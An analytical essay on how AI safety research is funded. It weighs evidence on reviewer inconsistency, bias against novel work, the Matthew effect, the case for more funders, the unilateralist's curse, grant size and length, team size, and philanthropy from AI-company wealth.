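Good proposals also lose by chance. *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket* (Wang, 2026) cites an Australian analysis that estimated how funding decisions would change with different reviewers. Of 620 funded grants, 59% would sometimes have been rejected. Only 9% of all 2,705 applications would have been funded every time. If safety funders are anywhere near this inconsistent, they reject many proposals, on every subject, that are as good as the ones they fund. So when a multi-agent proposal loses to a project of no higher quality, the reason may be chance rather than bias against multi-agent work.

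Wang's own study comes from machine learning, the closest field to AI safety in this literature. Wang tested whether a paper that one reviewer loves and the others don't is likely to be good work that the others overlooked. The study took 10,625 papers rejected by a major machine learning conference between 2017 and 2024 and simulated accepting some of them. Papers with one unusually enthusiastic reviewer later earned about as many citations as papers drawn by lottery. Papers with the best average scores did better, by 7.75 percentile points in one main comparison.

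This counts against the view that committees reject the best unusual work. But the study looked at finished papers rather than proposals, and it covers only the roughly 70% of eligible rejected papers whose citations Wang could verify. A funder may also learn less from a single high score than from a grant-maker's detailed knowledge of a project.

### How novel work fares later

If reviewers do mark down novelty, the mistake matters only if novel work is worth more than they think. In *Bias against novelty in science*, Wang, Veugelers and Stephan (2016) took more than a million papers published in 2001 and followed them for 14 years. (This is Jian Wang, while the conference study is by Haining Wang.) They called a paper novel if it cited a combination of journals that no earlier paper had cited together, and scored it higher if those journals had little to do with each other. Only 11% of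 papers were novel, and those scoring in the top 1% of their field were classed as highly novel.

Highly novel papers had 40% higher odds than comparable ordinary papers of being among the most-cited 1% in their field. Their citation counts were also less predictable, with 15% more dispersion. Even so, few highly novel papers reach the top 1%. If 10 of every 1,000 ordinary papers reach it, about 14 of every 1,000 highly novel ones do.

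Highly novel papers were less likely than others to be among the most cited in their first three years, but more likely from the fourth year on. Moderately novel papers took at least nine years to reach that point. Novel papers' citations also tended to come from other fields. Highly novel papers appeared in journals with an impact factor (a measure of average citations) 18% lower than expected. Wang and colleagues conclude that funders who judge researchers by recent citations and publication in prestigious journals will undervalue novel work.

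A safety funder could draw the opposite lesson. If AGI is a few years away, an idea that others take nine years to appreciate may be worth little, however good it is. This argument somewhat undervalues novel research, because a safety team can use a result long before it becomes famous, and ideas spread faster in AI than in most of science. Still, evidence that patience is worthwhile in ordinary science transfers poorly to a field where people believe they have little time.

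### Do early winners keep winning?

Even a fair funder can make small differences grow if an early grant makes the next one easier to get. Sociologists call this the Matthew effect. Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt (2018), in *The Matthew effect in science funding*, studied it in a Dutch program that funds recent PhDs. The program ranks applicants and funds everyone above a line, so the lowest-ranked winners and the highest-ranked losers are nearly identical. If their careers later diverge, the grant is the most likely cause.

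Of the narrow winners, 26% later won a mid-career grant, compared with 10% of the narrow losers. After eight years, the winners had received about €180,000 more on average, not counting the original €250,000 grant. They were also more likely to become full professors (28% compared with 19%). Yet the early grant didn't noticeably raise their citations or number of publications.

Part of the gap arose because losers gave up. Only 40% of the narrow losers applied for a mid-career grant, compared with 59% of the narrow winners. Dividing the success figures by these rates gives a success rate among applicants of about 25% for losers and 44% for winners. If the losers had applied as often as the winners and still succeeded 25% of the time, about 15% of them would have won a grant instead of 10%. By this rough calculation, discouragement accounts for five of the 16 points, and the losers' lower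 success rate accounts for the rest.

A much larger replication found a smaller effect. *The Matthew effect and early-career setbacks in research funding* (Traag, Brady and colleagues, 2025) analyzed 109,624 applications to 14 programs run by six funders in Europe and North America. Among applicants near the funding line, 20% of winners and 18% of losers later won another grant, a gap small enough that chance could explain it. A statistical model of all the applications found a clear effect, but it came almost entirely from winners applying again more often. The model estimated that 36% of winners would reapply within five years, compared with 29% of equally good losers. An earlier grant didn't reliably improve reviewers' scores.

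Traag and colleagues can't observe quality directly, so their model depends on assumptions about it. Still, their results suggest that the Dutch program was an unusually strong case, and that reviewers' deference to past winners is a smaller problem than rejected researchers' decisions to stop applying.

Rejection may also change what people study. Veugelers, Wang and Stephan's later paper on the European Research Council, *Do funding agencies select and enable novel research* (2025), found that unsuccessful applicants cut back on highly novel work. The paper cautiously suggests that these researchers had learned that novelty isn't rewarded.

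### What carries over to AI safety

A multi-agent proposal isn't necessarily novel. Research on interacting agents is an established academic field, so a test for collusion between language models isn't especially novel. Williams's decentralized collective intelligence is much closer to the most novel fifth of proposals in the medical school's competition, and so are entirely new approaches to aligning superintelligence. If safety funders penalize novelty as some other funders seem to, those ideas will be hurt most, and a lot of multi-agent safety work may avoid the penalty.

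Safety funders also choose grants differently. The medical school's evaluators didn't know who had written the proposals, whereas many safety grant-makers know their applicants or ask acquaintances about them. Blind experiments therefore can't detect favoritism toward well-connected people, which is Transformer's main concern. But the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Manifund let one enthusiast support a project that others dislike, so any penalty from averaging cautious opinions should be weaker there.

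Even a small penalty for novelty can matter when few applicants succeed. The Alignment Project funded fewer than 7.5% of its first-round applications. Suppose a proposal deserves to rank in the top 5%, but reviewers rank it 4.5 percentile points lower because it is novel. It would then be in the top 9.5% and would not be funded. A funder that accepts half its applications would still fund it.

The finding that rejected people stop applying is the most likely to carry over to AI safety. Safety researchers depend on a few funders, much as young Dutch scientists depend heavily on one program, and safety researchers can often earn far more in industry. Earlier rejections could therefore explain some of today's shortage of multi-agent proposals, if there is one. Funders could reduce this effect with little effort by telling near-winners how close they came, as Bol and colleagues suggest.

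These studies usually measure success by citations, which are the part that applies least well to AI safety. A paper on AI collusion could be widely cited and prevent no harm, or it could get almost no citations because one company read it and fixed the problem.

Safety funders could test for bias against a subject by writing pairs of short proposals with the same method, team and budget, where one version studies a single agent and the other studies several agents with different owners. Evaluators who agreed to take part would each read one version of each pair, chosen at random. If 50 evaluators read 16 proposals each, the 800 decisions would be roughly enough to detect a gap of ten percentage points in approval. Some of that gap could reflect an honest view that one subject matters more, so the evaluators would also have to rate each proposal's importance and its chance of success separately.

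## Would spreading the money produce better research?

A donor can ask whether having more funders would be better without first settling whether today's funders are biased. Jack Lewars, who advises large donors, argued in July 2026 that it would. He asks readers to imagine two versions of 2027 with the same total funding. In one, Coefficient Giving has doubled in size. In the other, there are two separate Coefficients, each of its present size. He prefers the second.

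### Two Coefficients or one twice as big?

Lewars sees five problems with a single dominant funder:

- Grantees depend on it so heavily that one program officer's uncertain judgment can decide whether they survive. Lewars has sat in strategy meetings where people asked what Coefficient would think.
- Its blind spots become everyone's. People in separate organizations are more likely to make up for one another's mistakes than colleagues in one office are.
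- A scandal or a loss of assets would hurt the whole field, as the collapse of FTX did when it supplied a much smaller share of the money.
- No funder is good at every size of grant. A $100 million grant and a $100,000 one need different checks, deadlines and tolerance for risk.
- It influences which causes and groups anyone evaluates at all, because smaller organizations usually follow its assessments.

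Lewars's test of overconcentration is whether another funder could become a grantee's main supporter if the current one left. This is more useful than adding up market shares, since a group might have only one realistic supporter even in a field with a dozen funders.

A group that depends on one funder is more likely to lose all its money at once. Suppose any funder has a 10% chance of dropping a grantee in a given year. A group with one funder then has a 10% chance of losing everything. If it gets half its money from each of two funders who decide independently, it has a 1% chance of losing everything and an 18% chance of losing half, which is much easier to survive.

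A second funder like Coefficient wouldn't solve the problem of grant sizes, though, because small grants would be just as expensive for it to assess. Solving that problem takes smaller funders, which Lewars also wants.

Lewars runs an advisory business for donors and manages a small global health fund, and tells readers to discount the argument because of those roles. Lewars also concedes that new funders would lose some economies of scale and might poach scarce senior grant-makers, hire people with the same views, make worse grants at first, or accidentally duplicate each other's grants.

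Spreading the money could also take more of applicants' time. *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* (Gigerenzer, Allen et al., 2025) cites a survey in which lead researchers spent an average of 116 hours on each proposal to the US National Science Foundation. If one application in five succeeds, a group that needs a $1 million grant would spend about 580 hours applying. A group that needs four $250,000 grants would spend about 2,320 hours, more than a full working year. A shared application, like the one Lightcone Commons uses, avoids most of this extra work because several evaluators can read the same form and still decide separately.

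Coefficient says it can typically recommend grants to outside donors that are 2–5 times as cost-effective as the last AI safety grants that Good Ventures funds. Coefficient was trying to attract donors when it wrote this. But if the figure is roughly right, a second large donor would be valuable even if it simply took Coefficient's advice, because it could pay for good work that Good Ventures turns down.

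### The unilateralist's curse

More funders also give a harmful project more chances to find a backer. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) argues that when several well-meaning people can each act without the others' consent, whoever most overestimates the action's value decides whether it happens. In 1859, for example, many people could have released rabbits in Australia. Thomas Austin thought a few would do little harm and released a dozen or two, and rabbits became one of the country's worst pests. *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) points out that the winner of an auction has a similar problem, because everybody else thought the item was worth less.

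If each of N funders independently backs a project with probability p, the chance that at least one backs it is 1 − (1 − p)^N. Suppose there are five funders, and each backs a good project with probability 0.3 and a harmful one with probability 0.1. The good project finds a backer 83% of the time (1 − 0.7^5) and the harmful one 41% of the time (1 − 0.9^5), compared with 30% and 10% if there were only one funder.

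Going from one funder to five raises the good project's chance of funding by 53 percentage points and the harmful one's by 31. If good and harmful projects are equally common, five funders are better than one as long as the damage from a harmful project is less than about 1.7 times the benefit from a good one. If there are ten good projects for every harmful one, the limit rises to about 17 times. Each additional funder is less useful than the one before, and the fifth adds 7.2 points to the good project's chances and 6.6 to the harmful one's.

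This example assumes that the five funders can afford every project they like. If they split one funder's budget instead, each would still spend the same share of its money on harmful projects as the single funder did, but the money would reach more of those projects in smaller amounts. That matters most when a small amount is enough to do damage. For example, someone could develop and publish a new way around a model's safeguards on a tiny budget. But the worst likely result of a study of attention in GPT-2 is a wasted grant, so the curse is a weak argument against spreading money for that kind of research.

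The funders' independence matters even more than their number. Suppose that on some projects all five share a single judgment, perhaps because they trained together and ask the same people for references, and that they judge the rest independently:

| Share of projects on which all five think alike | Good project finds a backer | Harmful project finds a backer |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 83% | 41% |
| 50% | 57% | 25% |
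| 80% | 41% | 16% |
| 100% | 30% | 10% |

Five funders who always agree choose no better or worse than one. New funders who hire from the same pool as Coefficient would therefore add little danger and little variety. They could still protect grantees against the loss of a single donor.

Ideally, funders would agree about which projects are dangerous and disagree about which are promising. In the example, good projects would then find a backer 83% of the time and harmful ones 10%. Funders could get closer to this by sharing evidence of harm but judging each project's promise independently.

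Bostrom and colleagues suggest sharing information, setting a higher bar when more people can act, or holding a vote. Requiring a majority of the five funders would cut the harmful project's chance of being funded to about 1%, but it would also cut the good project's chance to 16%. Requiring only two backers would give the good project a 47% chance and the harmful one 8%. Both figures are better than with a single funder, so a two-backer rule for risky projects could keep much of the benefit of having several funders.

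Bostrom and colleagues also raise a historical objection to their own argument. Much progress came from people who defied the majority, and some leaks most insiders would have opposed, such as Daniel Ellsberg's release of the Pentagon Papers, arguably did good. They reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that the unilateralist's curse may have usefully offset a strong pressure to conform. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a forum reply, argues that acting alone is usually beneficial. If Transformer is right that safety research clusters around the views of a close community, more willingness to act alone would probably help.

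### Does money go further in smaller grants?

Research on other sciences gives some support for smaller grants. Fortin and Currie (2013), in *Big Science vs. Little Science*, studied 374 Canadian university researchers in animal biology, chemistry, and ecology and evolution. They compared each researcher's grants over four years with the researcher's publications and the citations those publications received.

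They modeled impact as *a* × funding^*b*. If *b* is below 1, doubling a grant less than doubles the impact. For ecologists' paper counts, *b* was 0.39, so a researcher with twice the money published about 31% more papers. Giving the extra money to a second, similar researcher would have produced about 100% more papers.

Larger grants didn't reliably produce outstanding papers either. The best paper by a researcher with twice the average funding received 14% fewer citations, on average, than the best paper by either of two researchers with half as much money each. Two small grants also produced 20% more papers that were highly cited than one large grant did. The results for total citations are less clear, because the data in all three fields are also consistent with citations rising in proportion to funding.

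Most other studies have similar findings. *Concentration or dispersal of research funding?* (Aagaard, Kladakis and Nielsen, 2019) reviewed 92 papers, including 19 studies that compared grant size with results. In 17 of the 19, larger grants had no benefit, did worse, or brought smaller gains above a certain size. That size varied widely. In one American study, output fell above about $750,000 per lab, while another study found diminishing returns only above about $4.5 million per project. Mongeon (2016) also found diminishing returns among 12,720 researchers in Québec.

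Aagaard and colleagues conclude that grants can be too small as well as too large. *Size, Accumulation and Performance for Research Grants* reports that research groups seem to need around five to eight members, and that there is no conclusive evidence that larger groups are more efficient. Concentrated funding can also pay for expensive equipment and give researchers enough security to attempt risky work.

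In *The effectiveness of Japanese public funding to generate emerging topics*, Ohniwa, Takeyasu and Hibino (2023) studied researchers who received 182,810 Japanese grants in medicine and the life sciences. To measure whether the research opened up new subjects, they looked for fast-growing keywords in the researchers' papers, since citations are a poor measure of this. Researchers with larger grants used more of these keywords, but the smallest grants, under 5 million yen a year, produced the most of these keywords per yen.

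This calculation is biased toward small grants, because it attributes to each grant all the emerging keywords its holder published in the next six years. If a researcher would have used 100 of these keywords without any grant, a grant of 1 million yen would appear ten times as effective per yen as one of 10 million yen, even if neither made any difference.

Gigerenzer and colleagues note that no randomized trials support the general finding of diminishing returns. They also argue for funding more proposals because reviewers can't reliably rank the good ones. One analysis of US National Institutes of Health (NIH) grants found that review scores distinguished the top 2% of proposals but barely predicted the outcomes of those between 2% and 20%. Several open calls in AI safety have funded about 6–8% of applicants, so their cutoffs fall within the range where NIH scores had little predictive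 value.

A single funder could support more unfamiliar ideas without giving up control of its money. The Volkswagen Foundation has tried funding the few proposals that reviewers agree are best and choosing among the other strong ones by lottery. A lottery would help unfamiliar ideas that pass the first check and then lose by small margins, but not those that reviewers reject immediately.

These studies also apply only loosely to AI safety. The Canadian researchers already had university salaries, so even a small grant could pay for students and supplies. Independent safety researchers often need a grant to cover rent, and someone given half a salary might be unable to do any research.

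Most of the studies also compare grants made to individual researchers or labs, while the largest safety grants go to whole organizations. Dividing one of those grants between smaller organizations might not change the amount per researcher, but it would change how many people choose what to study. The studies of grant size provide little evidence about the effect of that change.

### Backing people for longer

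A grant's length and the freedom it gives may matter as much as its size. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2009) compared two ways of funding biologists. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute appoints scientists for five years, usually renews them at least once, and lets them change direction. Its first review is lenient, and scientists who fail a review get two more years of funding while they look for other support. A typical NIH grant lasts three to five years, pays for a specific project, and is hard to renew after a failure.

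Azoulay and colleagues studied 73 scientists who received Hughes support in 1993–95 and tracked their work through 2006, according to a blog summary of the study (Guild of Scientific Troubadours, 2009). They compared this group with NIH-funded scientists in the same fields who had won prestigious early-career prizes.

The Hughes scientists published 39% more papers overall and 96% more papers among the most-cited 1%. They also published 35% more papers that were cited less than their own least-cited earlier work. Their keywords were more novel and changed more after the appointment. The increase in both highly cited and poorly cited papers is what one would expect if secure funding encouraged people to take risks.

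The institute chose its scientists for their promise, so the comparison isn't an experiment. It also gave them money and status, which could have helped too, and Azoulay and colleagues could only partly separate these effects from the effect of its patience.

The study sometimes helps the case for spreading the money because it shows that cautious project review can hold back original work. But the Hughes institute is itself a centralized funder that spent almost $700 million a year on a select group. Its example suggests that Coefficient could encourage more original research by giving longer grants with fewer restrictions, even if the number of funders stayed the same.

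Grants to independent safety researchers can be much shorter. Logan Smith had to renew a stipend every six months, which leaves little time for an experiment to fail. A funder that expects AGI in two or three years might consider a five-year grant too long, but even an 18-month grant would give such a researcher three times as long to try something uncertain.

Researchers can sometimes pursue a project even when their funder advises against it. In 1980 the biologist Mario Capecchi asked the NIH to fund three projects. Reviewers liked two and recommended dropping the third, a method for altering chosen genes in mammals. Capecchi put almost all the effort into the third anyway, and later shared a Nobel Prize for it. Researchers who ignore reviewers' advice and fail are much less well known, so this case shows that reviewers can be badly wrong but not how often they are.

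### Are small teams more original?

People who want more money for small groups often cite *Large Teams Have Developed Science and Technology; Small Teams Have Disrupted It* (Wu, Wang and Evans, 2017), which analyzed more than 50 million papers, patents and software projects and measured whether each one displaced the work it built on. In October 2026, two new papers reopened the question of whether the finding is real.

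The measure, called the disruption index, depends on what later papers cite. Suppose six later papers cite a study but none of its references, two cite the study and at least one of its references, and two cite at least one of the references but not the study. The study's score is (6 − 2) / 10, or 0.4. A score near 1 means that later researchers cite the study instead of the earlier work it built on, and a score near −1 means that they cite the two together.

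Wu and colleagues found that papers became steadily less disruptive as teams grew. Single authors were as likely as teams of five to write a paper among the most-cited 5%, but their papers were 72% more likely to be highly disruptive. About two-thirds of the effect remained after adjusting for subject and comparing each scientist's work across teams of different sizes. *Investing for Discovery in Astronomy* (2019) concluded from this that small teams need access to telescopes and that policy should support teams of all sizes.

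Huang and Xie (2026), in *Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive*, argue that long reference lists produced most of this result. Suppose a paper that cites a study has a 5% chance of also citing each of the study's references. If the study has five references, 23% of the papers citing it will also cite at least one of them. If it has 30, 79% will. A study with more references therefore looks less disruptive even if it is just as original, and larger teams cite more references.

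When Huang and Xie randomly deleted references until teams of all sizes had similar numbers of them, the pattern reversed and larger teams scored as more disruptive. It also reversed under a new index that compares a study with one of its references at a time and averages the scores. They point out that Nobel-winning papers averaged 6.45 authors, compared with 2.22 for papers from the same fields and decades.

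In *Large Teams Consistently Develop Science*, Lin, Yang and Wu (2026) replied that the new index rates almost all important work as disruptive. Wu also led the original study. Of 107 Nobel-winning papers that scored below zero on the old index, 106 scored above zero on the new one. One of them reported a new state of matter in sodium soon after another team had produced it in rubidium, so it is odd to call the paper disruptive. Lin and colleagues also found that among papers with equally long reference lists, larger teams were still more likely to score in the lowest 5% on the old index.

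That last result addresses only part of the criticism. Lin and colleagues tested only the least disruptive papers, and large teams could write more of those and also more of the most disruptive ones. The two groups also disagree about whether the old index falls as reference lists get longer. Until someone resolves this disagreement, a donor shouldn't fund small groups on the assumption that they are more disruptive.

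Two other findings weaken the case for applying the original study to AI safety. Its pattern was inconsistent in fields such as computing, where researchers publish mainly at conferences that its data left out. Small teams that acknowledged money from several major government agencies were also no more disruptive than large teams. Wu and colleagues suggest that cautious reviewers may select conventional projects, or that committing to a plan may stop a small team from changing course. If so, giving small groups the same kind of grant as everyone else could remove the originality the funder wanted.

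### When sharing less helps

Funders and researchers who communicate constantly can converge on a mistake. *The communication structure of epistemic communities* (Zollman, 2007) used computer simulations of scientists who learn from their own experiments and from colleagues' results. In some conditions, the community was more likely to reach the truth when its members knew less about one another's results.

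Early bad luck can cause this. Suppose an established method works 50% of the time and a new one works 60% of the time, but nobody knows the second figure. In ten trials, the new method will succeed four times or fewer about 17% of the time. If everyone sees those results, they may all abandon the better method, and no further trials will correct the mistake. If only some people see them, others will keep testing it.

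The drawback of spreading the money is slower agreement. Zollman found a trade-off between a community's reliability and how quickly it reaches a conclusion. *How should we promote transient diversity in science?* similarly warns that measures to keep scientists diverse can do harm by delaying agreement on a theory that works. That delay is especially harmful if powerful AI is only a few years away.

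The benefit of sharing less also depends heavily on the model's settings. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (2017) found that it disappears under many reasonable ones. In a recent review, Zollman (2025) calls the relationship between networks and beliefs quite complex. The more general idea that a community benefits from exploring several approaches before settling on one holds up better.

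For safety funders, this complicates the remedy for the unilateralist's curse. Sharing everything would help them avoid harmful projects but could also lead them all to drop the same unfashionable idea after one disappointing result. It makes sense to share warnings quickly, because a dangerous project may be impossible to undo. Funders have less need to agree on which approach to collusion between AI agents looks best, since it would help if several teams tried different ones.

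### Donors who made their money in AI

Anthropic is heading for a public share sale, which would let its founders and staff donate far more of their wealth. Lewars estimates that wealth from AI companies could bring more than $37 billion to philanthropy, across all causes. Lewars thinks only the OpenAI Foundation, Anthropic's co-founders and the trust that helps govern Anthropic could rival Good Ventures in resources.

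Existing funders might struggle to spend this money. Coefficient and GiveWell, a charity evaluator that directs large sums to global health, together gave about $1.4 billion in 2025. Lewars doubts that a large organization can more than double in a year, which would limit them to about $2.8 billion in 2026. At that rate, spending $37 billion would take 13 years. The limit may be too strict for AI safety, where Coefficient expects its commitments to nearly triple in 2026. But that growth comes partly from very large grants, such as the one to Resolution, and more grants like that would do little for small groups.

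A small share of the new money could greatly expand a neglected area. If 1% of $37 billion went to multi-agent safety over ten years, the field would receive $37 million a year, nearly four times the total for the 2026 joint call.

Past projects suggest that these donors would fund such work. The AI Safety Fund, with money from four AI companies, paid for research on interacting agents, and Google DeepMind and Google.org helped fund the joint call. Anthropic has also experimented with plural values. With the Collective Intelligence Project, it asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for an AI model. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The resulting model was as capable as one that followed principles written by Anthropic's experts, and it showed less bias.

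The money may well also narrow the field. People tend to fund work they know, and Anthropic's staff know interpretability and other single-model research especially well. If these donors take advice from colleagues and hire grant-makers from the existing community, ten new foundations could make much the same choices as one. The donors might also prefer technical research to studies that would support strict regulation or hurt sales. A donor who still owns shares in an AI company has a direct financial interest in such studies, even if they try hard to ignore it.

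Funders who hold the same shares are also exposed to the same losses. Suppose five people from one company start separate foundations and keep most of their wealth in its stock. Even if they chose completely different grants, all five would have much less to give if the share price fell by half. Grantees funded by all five would be less secure than they appeared. Selling the shares and setting aside several years of grants in advance would reduce this risk and weaken the conflict of interest.

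New wealth from AI companies therefore seems more likely to widen the range of technical subjects than to support the companies' critics. Donors would widen that range further by letting people outside their own circle make some of the decisions. Lewars argues that plenty of capable people with different views work outside effective altruism, and points to the roughly 260,000 aid professionals who recently lost their jobs. Most would need help judging technical proposals, but they would be less likely to share the blind spots of people who learned about AI safety from the same few organizations. Donors who don't want to build a foundation could instead expand existing mid-sized funds, which already have staff and some track record.
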